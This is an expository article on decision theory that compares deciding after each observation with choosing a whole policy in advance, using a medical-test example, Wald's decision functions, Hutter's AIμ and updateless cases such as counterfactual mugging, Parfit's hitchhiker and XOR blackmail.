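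### Programs that never answer and programs as inputs

A table of histories has an action in every row, but a program may run forever on some inputs. For example, if two programs each start by simulating the other, every simulation starts another and neither program returns anything. Such programs compute a *partial function*, whose table has no action in some rows.

Writers on program equilibrium remove the gaps in several ways. Tennenholtz allowed only "loop-free" programs, according to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*. Duclaux and colleagues assume a set of programs in which every program halts on every other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* also allows a default that counts a program that never halts as defecting. This default fills every gap in the table, but in general no program can compute the completed table, because it would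 have to recognise every program that never halts. A program's table also omits how long the program takes to answer.

The table also causes a problem when the inputs are themselves strategies. Suppose a strategy were just a function that assigns C or D to each possible strategy of the opponent, and both players had the same n strategies. There are 2^n such functions, so n would have to equal 2^n, which is impossible for any whole number. Cantor's theorem rules this out for infinite collections as well.

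Program equilibrium avoids this problem by using texts as inputs. A text is a finite string of symbols, and any program can take any string as input, including its own text. Many functions from texts to actions have no program that computes them, so the number of strategies no longer has to equal the number of functions. This helps explain why Nesov prefers programs. A function can describe how an agent responds to programs, but it has to take those programs as code.

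### Moves that the strategy itself rules out

The table for the walker's two-round plan has six rows, but a strategy in game theory must cover all ten positions in which she might have to move. She decides whom to call in two of them and chooses a path in the other eight, one for each combination of forecast, call and answer. With two options in each position, there are 2^10 = 1,024 strategies. The table leaves out the four positions that follow calls she does not plan to make, such as calling the valley hut after a good forecast.

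A *reduced strategy* leaves these rows out because it specifies moves only at positions that its own earlier moves allow. Osborne's strategies "X, then Y" and "X, then Z" become a single reduced strategy, X, because choosing X ends the game. The walker has four ways to decide on her calls and, for each of these, 2^4 = 16 ways to choose a path at the four histories that remain possible. That gives 64 reduced strategies, each standing for 16 full ones with the same payoff.

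The count is also 64 if she remembers only the messages she has received. She then has two possible inputs in the first round and four in the second, which gives 2^6 = 64 functions for these six inputs. She loses nothing by forgetting whom she called, because she can work it out from the forecast and her own program. But if she dialled the wrong number by mistake, a reduced strategy would have no instruction for what followed.

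Mistakes are not the only reason to specify moves that the plan rules out. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns to stop a game or let it go on. Ann moves first, and the game ends after her second turn at the latest:

```
Ann ── stop: Ann 1, Bob 0
 └─ go on ── Bob ── stop: Ann 0, Bob 2
              └─ go on ── Ann ── stop:  Ann 3, Bob 1
                           └──── go on: Ann 2, Bob 4
```

On her second turn, Ann would do best to stop, because stopping gives her 3 and going on gives her 2. If Bob expects this, he stops on his turn, because stopping gives him 2 and going on gives him 1. Ann therefore stops at once and gets 1, since going on would give her 0. Her full strategy is "stop on the first turn, and stop on the second turn", although she never reaches the second turn.

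If only the unused part changed, so that Bob expected Ann to go on at her second turn, he would go on himself and get 4 instead of 2. Ann would then get 2 by going on at the start, so stopping would no longer be her best first move. The reduced strategy "stop" includes everything Ann will do, but it omits part of what makes stopping the right choice.

This makes it hard to read a strategy as only a plan of action, because Ann needs no plan for a turn she will not have. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that the conventional interpretation of a strategy is inconsistent with how game theorists use the concept. He endorsed the view that an equilibrium strategy describes a player's plan and the considerations that support its optimality. On that reading, Ann's second "stop" describes what Bob expects of her more than it instructs her.

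A common alternative treats the entry as the counterfactual that Ann would stop if she had a second turn. But Bob's turn comes only if Ann has already departed from her strategy, so it is not obvious why he should rely on the rest of it. Some game theorists avoid the problem by modelling only players' actual moves and beliefs, without strategies.

If Ann is a program, the unused entry has a more literal meaning. Her code has a branch for the second turn, and Bob could run the code on a history that reaches that turn to see what it returns. But the same code returns "stop" on the first turn. If the game continues anyway, Bob has evidence that Ann is not running the code he read, or that something went wrong when she ran it.

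## When deciding after each observation gives the same result

The walker who updated on the forecast took the same paths as the walker who compared four policies beforehand. This happened because the example meets a few conditions under which deciding after each observation and choosing a whole policy beforehand always lead to the same behaviour. The proof is short, and each condition supports a particular step.

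### A medical test

A disease affects 10% of a doctor's patients. A test for it comes back positive for 90% of ill patients (its *sensitivity*) and 20% of healthy ones (its *false positive rate*). Treatment always works and costs 10 units, whether or not the patient is ill. Leaving the disease untreated costs 60 units. The doctor sees the test result and then decides whether to treat.

| | Positive | Negative |
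|---|---|---|
| ill | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| healthy | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| total | 0.27 | 0.73 |

She has four policies, which she can compare before the test:

| Policy | Expected cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| always treat | 10 | −10 |
| never treat | 0.10 × 60 | −6 |
| treat on a positive result | 0.27 × 10 + 0.01 × 60 | −3.3 |
| treat on a negative result | 0.73 × 10 + 0.09 × 60 | −12.7 |

She can instead wait for the result before deciding. After a positive result, the probability of disease is 0.09/0.27 = 1/3. Leaving the patient untreated then gives −20 on average and treating gives −10, so she treats. After a negative result, the probability is 0.01/0.73 = 1/73, and not treating gives about −0.82 on average, so she doesn't treat. The average over the two results is 0.27 × (−10) + 0.73 × (−60/73) = −3.3, the same as for the best policy.

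### Why the maximisation splits

The proof starts from the sum that whole-policy choice maximises, Σ P(ω) · u(f(o(ω)), ω) for a policy f, and groups the states ω by the observation that the agent receives in them. Let P(o) be the total probability of the states in which it observes o, and let E[u(a) | o] be the expected utility of action a after updating on o. Since P(ω) = P(o) · P(ω | o) for every state in the group, the sum becomes

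Σ P(o) · E[u(f(o)) | o],

with one term for each observation. The equivalence is the equation

max over f of Σ P(o) · E[u(f(o)) | o] = Σ P(o) · max over a of E[u(a) | o].

The left side is the value of whole-policy choice, and the right side is the value of act-by-act choice. No policy can exceed the right side, because each term in a policy's value is at most the largest that any action could make it. A policy that assigns a best action to each observation attains this bound, so the two sides are equal.

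The proof works because each term contains only its own f(o). In the doctor's case there are two terms:

| Result | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| positive | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| negative | −7.3 | −0.6 |

As in the walker's table, a policy's score is the sum of one entry from each row, so she picks the higher entry in each row. Updating on a positive result divides the first row by 0.27, which gives −10 and −20. This changes the size of the entries but not their order, so she makes the same choice with or without updating.

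The converse also holds for observations with positive probability. If a policy prescribes an inferior action after one of them, replacing only that action with a better one raises the total. A policy is therefore best by the prior exactly when it prescribes a best action after every such observation. If two actions tie for best after an observation, both methods allow either.

Reference works rely on this result when they define the same idea in different ways. In *Bayesian decision function*, Shiryaev defines a whole rule that assigns a decision to each result of an experiment and minimises expected loss. In *Bayes Decision Rule*, Weisstein starts from a single observation and picks the action with the lowest expected loss after updating. In *Review of Bayesian Decision Theory*, Breuel connects the two by minimising the risk at each observation to minimise the overall risk.

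If an observation has probability zero, neither method determines how to respond to it. Suppose the test could also read "unclear", but the doctor gives this reading probability zero. Its row in the table contains only zeros, so every response to it is equally good under the prior. Updating doesn't help either, because she would have to divide zero by zero. She could get an answer by giving the reading a tiny probability, but the answer would depend on how likely she made it for ill patients relative to healthy ones. If it is equally likely for both, the probability of disease stays at 10%, and she shouldn't treat. If it is three times as likely for ill patients, the probability rises to 25%, and she should treat.

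### What the proof assumes

The chance of each observation must be the same under every policy. If P(o) depended on f, how the doctor responds to a positive result could also change the weight of the negative row. Suppose patients take fewer precautions when they know she treats positive results, so the disease rate rises from 10% to 40%. Treating on a positive result would then score −7.2, worse than the −6 for never treating. Yet after seeing a positive result, she would still do better to treat.

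An answer must also affect the outcome only in cases where its observation occurs. This fails if, for example, the doctor has to order the drug before the test, at a cost of 3 per patient, whenever her policy might use it. The order then costs 3 even for patients who test negative, because she would have treated them after a positive result. Treating on a positive result scores −6.3, so never treating is again the better policy. She can restore the premise by counting the order as a separate, earlier decision. A predictor that acts on what the agent would do after an observation can break the premise without giving the agent any earlier decision to make.

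Grouping the states assumes that no observation occurs more than once on any path through the tree. Each state then belongs to exactly one group, and the probabilities P(o) add up to 1. If the same program runs more than once on the same observation, a single policy entry determines several actions, and the groups overlap.

The doctor must also be free to choose each answer separately, without a shared limit. Suppose she has enough of the drug for only 20% of her patients. Treating everyone who tests positive would require enough for 27%, so she cannot take the larger entry in each row. Her best policy within the limit is to treat 20 out of every 27 patients who test positive, chosen at random. This policy loses 0.20 × 10 for treatment, 0.07 × 20 for the positive patients she leaves out and 0.01 × 60 for the ill patients who test negative, for a score of −4.0.

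Adding a penalty for each dose can partly restore the ability to decide separately for each observation. A penalty of 10 raises the expected loss from treating a positive patient to 20, the same as from leaving that patient untreated. She is then indifferent between the two, so the penalty doesn't determine how many positive patients she should treat. A limit on the length of the agent's program would also tie its answers together, since a complicated answer to one observation would leave less room for the others.

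Finally, the agent must maximise expected utility. Suppose the hospital sets a ceiling of 1% on the probability that a patient is ill and goes untreated, and wants the lowest expected loss within that ceiling. Before the test, a policy of treating only patients who test positive just meets the ceiling, because it leaves 1% of all patients ill and untreated. It also has a lower expected loss than always treating, the only other policy that meets the ceiling. But after a negative result, the probability of disease is 1/73, or about 1.4%, so a doctor who applies the ceiling at that point has to treat. If she applies it after every result, she treats everyone and scores −10 instead of −3.3.

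### Decision functions and two modes of analysis

The whole-policy form of the problem was standard in mathematical statistics by the mid-twentieth century. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) describes a statistician who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample. Accepting is better if the unknown share of defective units is below some level. Wald's *decision function* assigns an action to every possible sample, and the statistician must choose one such function "to be adopted for carrying out the experiment and for making a terminal decision". The function may also assign a further set of units to inspect, after which the statistician applies it again to everything observed so far.

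Wald called the adoption of a decision function "inductive behavior". Neyman (1962) later posed the problem in much the same way, asking how best to define a function from observations to actions.

Wald judged a decision function by its *risk*, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of collecting the data. The risk depends on the unknown facts. For the doctor, leaving aside the cost of the test, the four policies have these risks:

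| Policy | Risk if the patient is ill | Risk if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| always treat | 10 | 10 |
| never treat | 60 | 0 |
| treat on a positive result | 15 | 2 |
| treat on a negative result | 55 | 8 |

This table doesn't use the 10% disease rate. Even without it, she can reject treating on a negative result, because treating on a positive one has a lower risk in both columns. But she cannot rank the remaining three policies, and she cannot update because she has no prior.

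Given a prior, she can use it to weight and average the risks for ill and healthy patients. If 10% of patients are ill, treating on a positive result has an average risk of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.3. A decision function that minimises this average is a *Bayes solution*. The Bayes solution is never to treat if the disease rate is below about 4.3%, always to treat if it is above about 61.5%, and to treat on a positive result if it is in between.

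Each policy that survived the comparison is therefore best for some prior. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved more generally that, under weak conditions, for any decision procedure there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher, whatever the facts are. Given the equivalence, a statistician without a prior can still limit the search to policies that an agent could follow by starting from some prior, updating on each observation, and choosing one act at a time.

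Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961), call the two approaches "the two basic modes of analysis". In *normal-form analysis*, the statistician compares the expected utilities of complete decision rules. In *extensive-form analysis*, the statistician starts with the last decisions in the tree, replaces each with the expected utility of its best option, and works back to the beginning. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, cite the book for the result that the two forms are equivalent under expected utility.

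### Several decisions in a row

Working back from the end in this way is called *backward induction*, and it extends the proof to problems with any finite number of steps. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) studies a statistician who can, at each stage, either stop and act or pay for more information. *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1950) gives recursion formulas for the best policies in such problems.

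Suppose the doctor may now use the test up to twice on each patient, at a cost of 1 each time, and that the errors in the two tests are independent once one knows whether the patient is ill. She starts with the last decisions:

- After two positive results, the probability of disease is 9/13. She treats, at a cost of 10.
- After a positive and then a negative result, the probability is 1/17. She doesn't treat, at an expected cost of about 3.53.

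Next, she considers what to do after one positive result. A second test will be positive with probability 13/30, so testing again has an expected cost of 1 + (13/30) × 10 + (17/30) × (60/17) = 7.33. This is less than 10, the cost of treating at once. After one negative result, a second test isn't worthwhile, because she would leave the patient untreated whatever it showed. Her expected cost is then 0.82.

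She can now calculate the expected cost of taking the first test, which is 1 + 0.27 × 7.33 + 0.73 × 0.82 = 3.58. Without any test, her lowest expected cost is 6, from not treating. She therefore tests once, repeats the test if the result is positive, and treats only after two positive results.

Choosing a whole policy at the start gives the same answer. After the first result, she can treat, stop without treating, or test again and use one of four rules for the second result. That gives six options after each of the two possible first results, or 36 combinations. Adding the two policies that involve no test leaves 38 reduced strategies to compare. Under the best one, the average cost before testing is 19.5 for an ill patient and 0.4 for a healthy one. The tests add an expected cost of 1.27, so the total is 0.1 × 19.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 1.27 = 3.58.

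The general proof repeats the one-step argument. With perfect recall, every final decision has its own history, so the agent can choose the best action after each history separately. Once the agent has replaced those decisions with their values, the decisions before them become the last ones, and the argument applies again. Earlier actions may affect later observations, as the doctor's decision to repeat the test does, but the argument still holds because those actions are part of the history. The proof applies only if observations don't depend on the rest of the policy in some other way.

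In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter proved the equivalence for AIμ, a very general model of an agent. In each cycle, the agent produces an output y, and the environment returns an input x that includes a reward. The agent knows the probabilities of different environments, written μ.

Hutter gave two definitions of what the agent does. In the functional form, the agent picks a complete policy p with the highest expected total reward. It averages over all deterministic environments that fit the history so far, weighted by μ. In the recursive form, it calculates the value of a history h by

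V(h) = max over y of Σ μ(x | h, y) · [r(x) + V(hyx)],

where the sum runs over the possible inputs, r(x) is the reward contained in x, and hyx is the history extended by one cycle. After the final cycle the value is zero. The agent then produces the output that attains the maximum.

To show that the two forms lead to the same outputs, Hutter worked through the case of an agent in its second cycle that looks ahead to the end of the third. A policy for those cycles consists of an output y₂ and a function y₃(·), which gives the third output for each possible second input x₂. Hutter exchanged the maximum over functions with the sum over inputs:

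max over y₃(·) of Σ over x₂ = Σ over x₂ of max over y₃.

This is the same step as in the medical example. The left side is the result of choosing all the answers at once, and the right side is the result of choosing the best answer for each input. Hutter proved only this case in detail, remarking that the general proof is completely analogous but has messier notation. The later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the result as a theorem, assuming that the sets of inputs and outputs are finite, the rewards are bounded and the agent looks ahead a finite number of cycles.

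The model also includes most of the premises listed above. An environment in AIμ can respond only to outputs the agent has already produced, not to those it would have produced for other inputs. The agent uses its complete history, so no situation occurs twice, and it chooses among all functions from histories to outputs, however complex. Hutter's theorem therefore covers a very wide range of environments that respond to actual outputs, but it doesn't cover predictors.

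The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to the plan it made in the first cycle. It will if it always looks ahead to the same final cycle, but Hutter also allows a horizon that moves forward with the agent, and then its plan can change. Suppose a fruit is worth k units if the agent picks it in cycle k, and the agent looks only as far as the next cycle. In cycle 1 it plans to wait and pick the fruit in cycle 2. In cycle 2 it sees that the fruit will be worth 3 in cycle 3, so it waits again. As long as the fruit keeps growing, the agent never picks it. The functional and recursive forms agree in every cycle, but the sum they maximise changes from one cycle to the next.

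### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Huntley and Troffaes asked which other rules of choice preserve the equivalence. Their rules need not use probabilities or utilities and only have to select one or more acceptable options from any set, given what has happened so far. But they assume that the rule doesn't depend on the decision taken, which corresponds to the premise that the policy must not affect the chances.

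A rule is *subtree perfect* if its choices in a later part of a decision tree do not depend on the rest of the tree. Suppose someone can take scones now or go on to a second stage and choose between cake and ice cream. If the rule selects the plan of refusing the scones and then choosing ice cream, it must also select ice cream when the person is offered only the second stage.

Huntley and Troffaes proved that applying a rule to complete policies gives subtree-perfect results exactly when the rule meets three conditions:

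- If two options give the same payoffs throughout an event, the rule treats them alike once that event has occurred.
- If a shorter menu contains some of the options that are acceptable on a longer one, those are exactly the acceptable options on the shorter menu. This is equivalent to ranking all options from best to worst, with ties allowed.
- Adding the same payoffs outside an event makes no difference to which options are acceptable within it.

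A rule that meets all three conditions has an act-by-act form that accepts exactly the same policies. Maximising expected utility meets them, provided that no branch has probability zero. The hospital's 1% ceiling fails the third condition. Whether the hospital may leave patients who test negative untreated depends on whether the ceiling applies to them alone or to all patients together.

One of the examples of failure in the paper uses *pointwise dominance*. This rule rejects an option only if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The example has three options, X, Y and Z, and the following payoffs, which depend on a coin toss, reproduce its structure:

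| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

The agent may take Z at once or go on to a second stage, where it chooses between X and Y. If it compares complete plans, it rejects X, because Z pays more whether the coin lands heads or tails. It accepts both Y and Z, since Y is better on heads and Z is better on tails. At the second stage, Z is no longer available, so X becomes acceptable because it beats Y on tails. An agent that decides at each stage could therefore pass up Z intending to choose Y, then choose X, and end up with 1 instead of a certain 2.

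The rule fails the second condition because X is acceptable on the shorter menu but not on the longer one. Backward induction still finds the right set of plans, as long as the agent carries both X and Y back to the first stage and compares them with Z there. Huntley and Troffaes thus showed that backward induction can work without subtree perfectness.

The same happens with *E-admissibility*, a rule for agents who cannot settle on one probability distribution. It accepts any option that is best under at least one distribution the agent considers plausible. Suppose the doctor, using a single free test, doesn't know whether the disease rate is 2% or 70%. If she chooses a policy before testing, she accepts only never treating, which is best at 2%, and always treating, which is best at 70%. But if she waits for the result, she accepts both treatment and no treatment after either result. She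 might then treat only after a positive result, or only after a negative one, although neither policy is best at either rate.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such failures count against a rule. Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and advise careful thought before giving it up, but they note that Mark Machina and Edward McClennen have tried to justify violating it. Huntley and Troffaes also do not claim that comparing complete policies is always the right method, because a person may be able to abandon a policy when they reach a later decision. They suggest that one could accept the method only where this is impossible, for example because the person has instructed others in advance to carry the policy out.

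## When the world responds to answers the agent would have given

The doctor could decide after each test result because her expected utility split into one term per result, and each term contained only her answer to that result. Expected utility no longer splits this way when part of the world runs the agent's program on an observation the agent doesn't receive and then acts on the output. In the cases below, f is the agent's program, and each world program shows which inputs the world runs f on.

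### Counterfactual mugging

Omega, LessWrong's usual name for a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent 100 if the agent would have paid on tails. Nesov (2009) described the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* with $100 and $10,000.

```
def world():
    on_tails = -10 if f("tails") == "pay" else 0
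    on_heads = 100 if f("tails") == "pay" else 0
    return 0.5 * on_tails + 0.5 * on_heads
```

The input "tails" stands for everything the agent knows when Omega asks for the money. On heads it has nothing to decide, so only two policies matter:

| Answer to "tails" | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | −10 | 100 | 45 |
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates on tails ignores the heads branch, compares −10 for paying with 0 for refusing, and refuses. Nesov pointed out that someone who knew of the offer beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars for refusing, but in his story the agent hears of the offer only after the toss. People disagree about whether paying is still rational at that point. The table shows only which policy has the higher expected value under the prior.

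Grouping the states by observation, as in the doctor's case, puts the heads state in its own group, even though its payoff depends on f("tails"). Grouping the payoffs by the input on which the world runs f puts both under "tails" and gives 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45. The agent can therefore still work out f("tails") separately, but the answer's score is no longer the agent's expected utility after updating on tails.

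In a symmetric version, neither coin result is luckier than the other, because Omega makes the same offer after both. It asks for 10, and afterwards pays 100 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| always pay | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| pay only on heads | −10 | 100 | 45 |
| pay only on tails | 100 | −10 | 45 |
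| never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates on the coin refuses to pay whichever way the coin lands and is certain to get 0, while an agent that always pays is certain to get 90.

The two answers depend on each other if Omega instead pays the 100 only when the agent would pay on both sides. Always paying is still worth 90 and never paying 0, but paying on one side only is now worth −5. An agent that starts from never paying and considers changing one answer at a time will change neither, because each change alone loses 5, although both together gain 90. Never paying is a Nash equilibrium between the agent on heads and the agent on tails, even though the two want the same thing. Regrouping the payoffs doesn't help here, so the agent has to compare whole policies, as UDT1.1 does.

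### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Sawin's sketch of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver's decision to stop was the input. The story becomes more puzzling if the input is the passenger's arrival in town, where he has to decide whether to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the loss from being left in the desert at 1,000,000 and the payment at 1,000. If the driver predicts perfectly, the world program is:

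```
def world():
    if f("in town") == "refuse":      # the driver's prediction
        return -1000000               # left in the desert
    if f("in town") == "pay":         # the passenger's choice
        return -1000
    return 0                          # rescued without paying
```

The last line never runs, because both calls run the same code on the same input. A policy of paying is worth −1,000, and a policy of refusing is worth −1,000,000.

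The observation "in town" has probability 1 under the first policy and 0 under the second, but the proof required each observation to have the same probability under every policy. A passenger who takes his arrival for granted compares −1,000 with 0 and refuses to pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. A passenger who follows either theory and foresees this cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves him behind.

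Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver 99% accuracy. If she predicts payers and refusers equally well, the paying policy is worth 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990, and the refusing policy is worth −990,000. Paying remains the better policy down to an accuracy just over 50%. But a passenger who has already arrived and compares only the two acts finds refusing better by 1,000, however accurate the driver is.

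Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the hitchhiker's problem is equivalent to a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts 1,000,000 in the second box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the 1,000 in the first. The agent may see the second box full or empty, so it has four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

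| On "full" | On "empty" | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | take one box | 990,000 |
| take one box | take both | 990,010 |
| take both | take one box | 10,010 |
| take both | take both | 11,000 |

Under the best policy, the agent leaves the 1,000 when it sees the million and takes the 1,000 when the other box is empty. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the framing, since one story emphasizes death in the desert and the other emphasizes money on a table.

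The example also shows that information can make an agent worse off. If the second box is opaque, an evidential agent takes it alone and expects 990,000. If both boxes are transparent, the same agent takes both whatever it sees and expects 11,000, so it would be better off wearing a blindfold. By contrast, a free test could never have made the doctor worse off, because she could have ignored the result.

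Yudkowsky and Soares propose *functional decision theory*, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision function instead of a single physical act. When the agent sees a full box, it uses that observation to identify which output to vary, here f("full"), but does not update on it. So when it imagines taking both boxes, it imagines a world in which the second box is probably empty, even though it can see the million.

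### Answers to inputs that never occur

The doctor's response to a reading with probability zero did not affect her expected utility. The observation "in town" also has probability zero for a passenger who would refuse to pay, but his response to it costs him 1,000,000.

The policy f must therefore include an answer for "in town". Without one, the world program would fail at the driver's prediction, before anything had determined whether the passenger reaches town. A reduced strategy, which omits every position that the strategy itself rules out, does not work here. The refusing policy rules out "in town" only because of its answer to "in town", so deleting that answer would also delete the reason for omitting it.

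It is less obvious what the driver is predicting. She seems to ask what the passenger would do if he were in town. But if she is infallible and he is someone who refuses to pay, he cannot be in town, so assuming that he is there leads to a contradiction. *Perfect Predictor*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that any statement follows from a contradiction. One could therefore prove both that he pays and that he refuses.

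Probabilities run into the same difficulty. The chance that he pays, given that he is in town, is

P(pays and in town) / P(in town),

which for this passenger is 0/0. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the same point about actions. In a deterministic world that the agent describes accurately enough, any action it does not take has probability zero, and it cannot evaluate the action by conditioning on it.

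One remedy is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post, gives an example in which she draws a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it is 1, picks the passenger up whatever she predicts. Refusers then sometimes reach town, so the question makes sense again. The post's objection is that an agent may reasonably want to treat an infallible driver differently from a nearly infallible one, in which case the remedy replaces the original problem with a different one.

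The post's own solution is to ask about an input instead of a situation. A passenger who pays observes the rules of the problem, the desert, and then the town, and this sequence is consistent. The driver can feed the same sequence to the program of a passenger who refuses and see what it outputs. In the post's formal version, one algorithm turns the observations into a label for a model of the world, and a second maps the label to an action. The label exists even if its model is inconsistent with the agent's own program, so the second algorithm always has an input.

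Describing the agent as a program with parameters has the same effect. The expression f("in town") means the output of some code on a piece of text. Running the code does not require assuming that the passenger is in town, just as a technician in a cold room can enter a reading of 90 degrees into a thermostat's program to see whether the heating switches off. Updateless decision theory works in much the same way, since its mappings include entries for observations that the agent could not consistently make.

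A refuser who found himself in town would have to conclude that his model was wrong, and probably that the driver makes mistakes. He might also suspect that he is the driver's simulation of him. Soares and Fallenstein write that an agent choosing by policy acts as if it could not tell whether it is making an observation or is part of someone's prediction. The driver's perfect accuracy depends on the agent being unable to tell these apart. If her simulation gave f a slightly different input, such as "in town, simulated", a program could answer "pay" to that input and "refuse" to the real one, and the last line of the world program could run.

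### XOR blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, an agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the agent 10,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the termites are there and works out what the agent would do on receiving a letter that demands 100. She sends the letter if exactly one of two statements is true, "the house has termites" and "the agent pays on receiving the letter". She explains all this in the letter. The problem is named after this condition, which logicians call *exclusive or* (XOR).

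```
def world():
    total = 0
    for weight, termites in [(0.01, True), (0.99, False)]:
        pays = (f("letter") == "pay")
        letter = (termites != pays)       # exactly one is true
        cost = 10000 if termites else 0
        if letter and pays:
            cost += 100
        total -= weight * cost
    return total
```

The world program runs f on "letter" whether or not it goes on to send one.

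| Answer to "letter" | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | no letter, −10,000 | letter, −100 | −199 |
| refuse | letter, −10,000 | no letter, 0 | −100 |

Each policy leaves the chance of termites at 1%. They differ in when the letter arrives, and paying ensures that it arrives in the 99% of cases where the house has no termites. Refusing costs no more than paying if there are termites and 100 less if there are not.

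The case comes from Soares and Fallenstein. In their version, a trading program has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a corporate scandal and receives a demand for $100 million. By the same calculation, paying has an expected cost of $100.2 million and refusing has an expected cost of $0.6 million.

Evidential decision theory nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has arrived. Suppose the agent thinks beforehand that it would pay with probability p. There are four possible combinations:

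| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| termites | 0.01p, no letter | 0.01(1 − p), letter |
| no termites | 0.99p, letter | 0.99(1 − p), no letter |

The letter's arrival rules out the two combinations in which no letter arrives. If the agent also conditions on paying, only the lower left cell remains, so the house is certainly free of termites and the agent loses 100. If it conditions on refusing, only the upper right cell remains, so the house certainly has termites and the agent loses 10,000. The agent therefore compares −100 with −10,000, whatever the value of p.

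The calculation is correct about the people who receive letters, since those who pay do have sound houses. But it leaves out how often letters arrive, and an agent that pays receives them 99 times as often as one that refuses. If the evidential agent conditions on its whole policy before any letter arrives, it calculates −199 for paying and −100 for refusing, so it refuses. Of the two evidential theories that Everitt, Leike and Hutter distinguished, the one that treats the next action as evidence therefore favors paying, while the one that treats the whole policy as evidence favors refusing.

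According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the evidential agent pays even if it knows exactly how it reasons. The only way to stop it is to set p to zero, which makes conditioning on payment undefined, so the agent cannot consider paying at all.

An agent using causal decision theory refuses to pay, because paying does not affect whether there are termites. XOR blackmail is therefore an argument against treating one's own act as further evidence, but it gives no reason to avoid updating on the letter. Counterfactual mugging and the hitchhiker's problem are stronger objections to updating, because in both, a causal agent that updates does worse than one that follows the best policy.

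Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, take XOR blackmail to support the philosopher David Lewis's charge that evidential theory recommends "managing the news". They also give a case without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. Before he learns his fate, he twice sees a light that is green for heads and red for tails, but is wrong one time in ten. Whenever he sees red, he may pay 1 dollar to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers then erase his memory, and he is sure he would decide the same way each time.

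If he refuses to pay, his probability of torture after seeing a red light is 90%. If he pays, the light he sees may be one he rigged himself, so it is weaker evidence and the probability is lower. An evidential agent who fears torture enough therefore pays. A policy of paying costs $1.09 on average and leaves the probability of torture at one half. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument relies on disputed assumptions about belief after memory loss.

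In the wiki entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name XOR blackmail because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The sender didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a case with a real threat. A blackmailer can start a computer program that will publish damaging information, costing the agent 1,000,000, unless the agent pays her 1,000 within a day. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If her prediction is perfect, an agent with a policy of paying loses 1,000, while one with a policy of refusing loses nothing because she never starts the program.

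Refusing is still the better policy if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than 0.1% of the time. At 0.09%, refusing loses 900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that after such a mistake their agent would refuse even while holding the letter and knowing about the mistake.

### Environments that depend on the whole policy

In these problems, the chance of each course of events depends on the agent's whole policy. Let h be a complete history, meaning everything that happens to the agent and everything it does, and let P(h | π) be the probability of h if the agent follows policy π. Whole-policy choice maximises

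Σ P(h | π) · U(h),

where U(h) is the utility of the history and the sum runs over all histories. The probabilities for the three main cases, with a perfect predictor in each, are:

| Problem | If the policy pays | If the policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| counterfactual mugging | 0.5: tails, pays 10; 0.5: heads, receives 100 | 0.5: tails, keeps 10; 0.5: heads, receives nothing |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | 1: reaches town, pays | 1: left in the desert |
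| XOR blackmail | 0.01: termites, no letter; 0.99: no termites, letter, pays | 0.01: termites, letter, refuses; 0.99: no termites, no letter |

In counterfactual mugging, the chance of observing tails is 0.5 under either policy. The policy affects only what happens after heads, through an answer the agent never gives in that case. In the other two cases, the policy also affects whether the agent makes the observation.

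This differs from Hutter's AIμ only in how the probability of the next input x is defined. In AIμ, that probability is μ(x | h, y), which depends on the history h and the agent's latest output y. Replacing it with e(x | h, π) lets the environment depend on every answer in the policy π, including answers to histories that never happen. Hutter's environments are the special case in which e ignores all of π except the outputs the agent has already produced.

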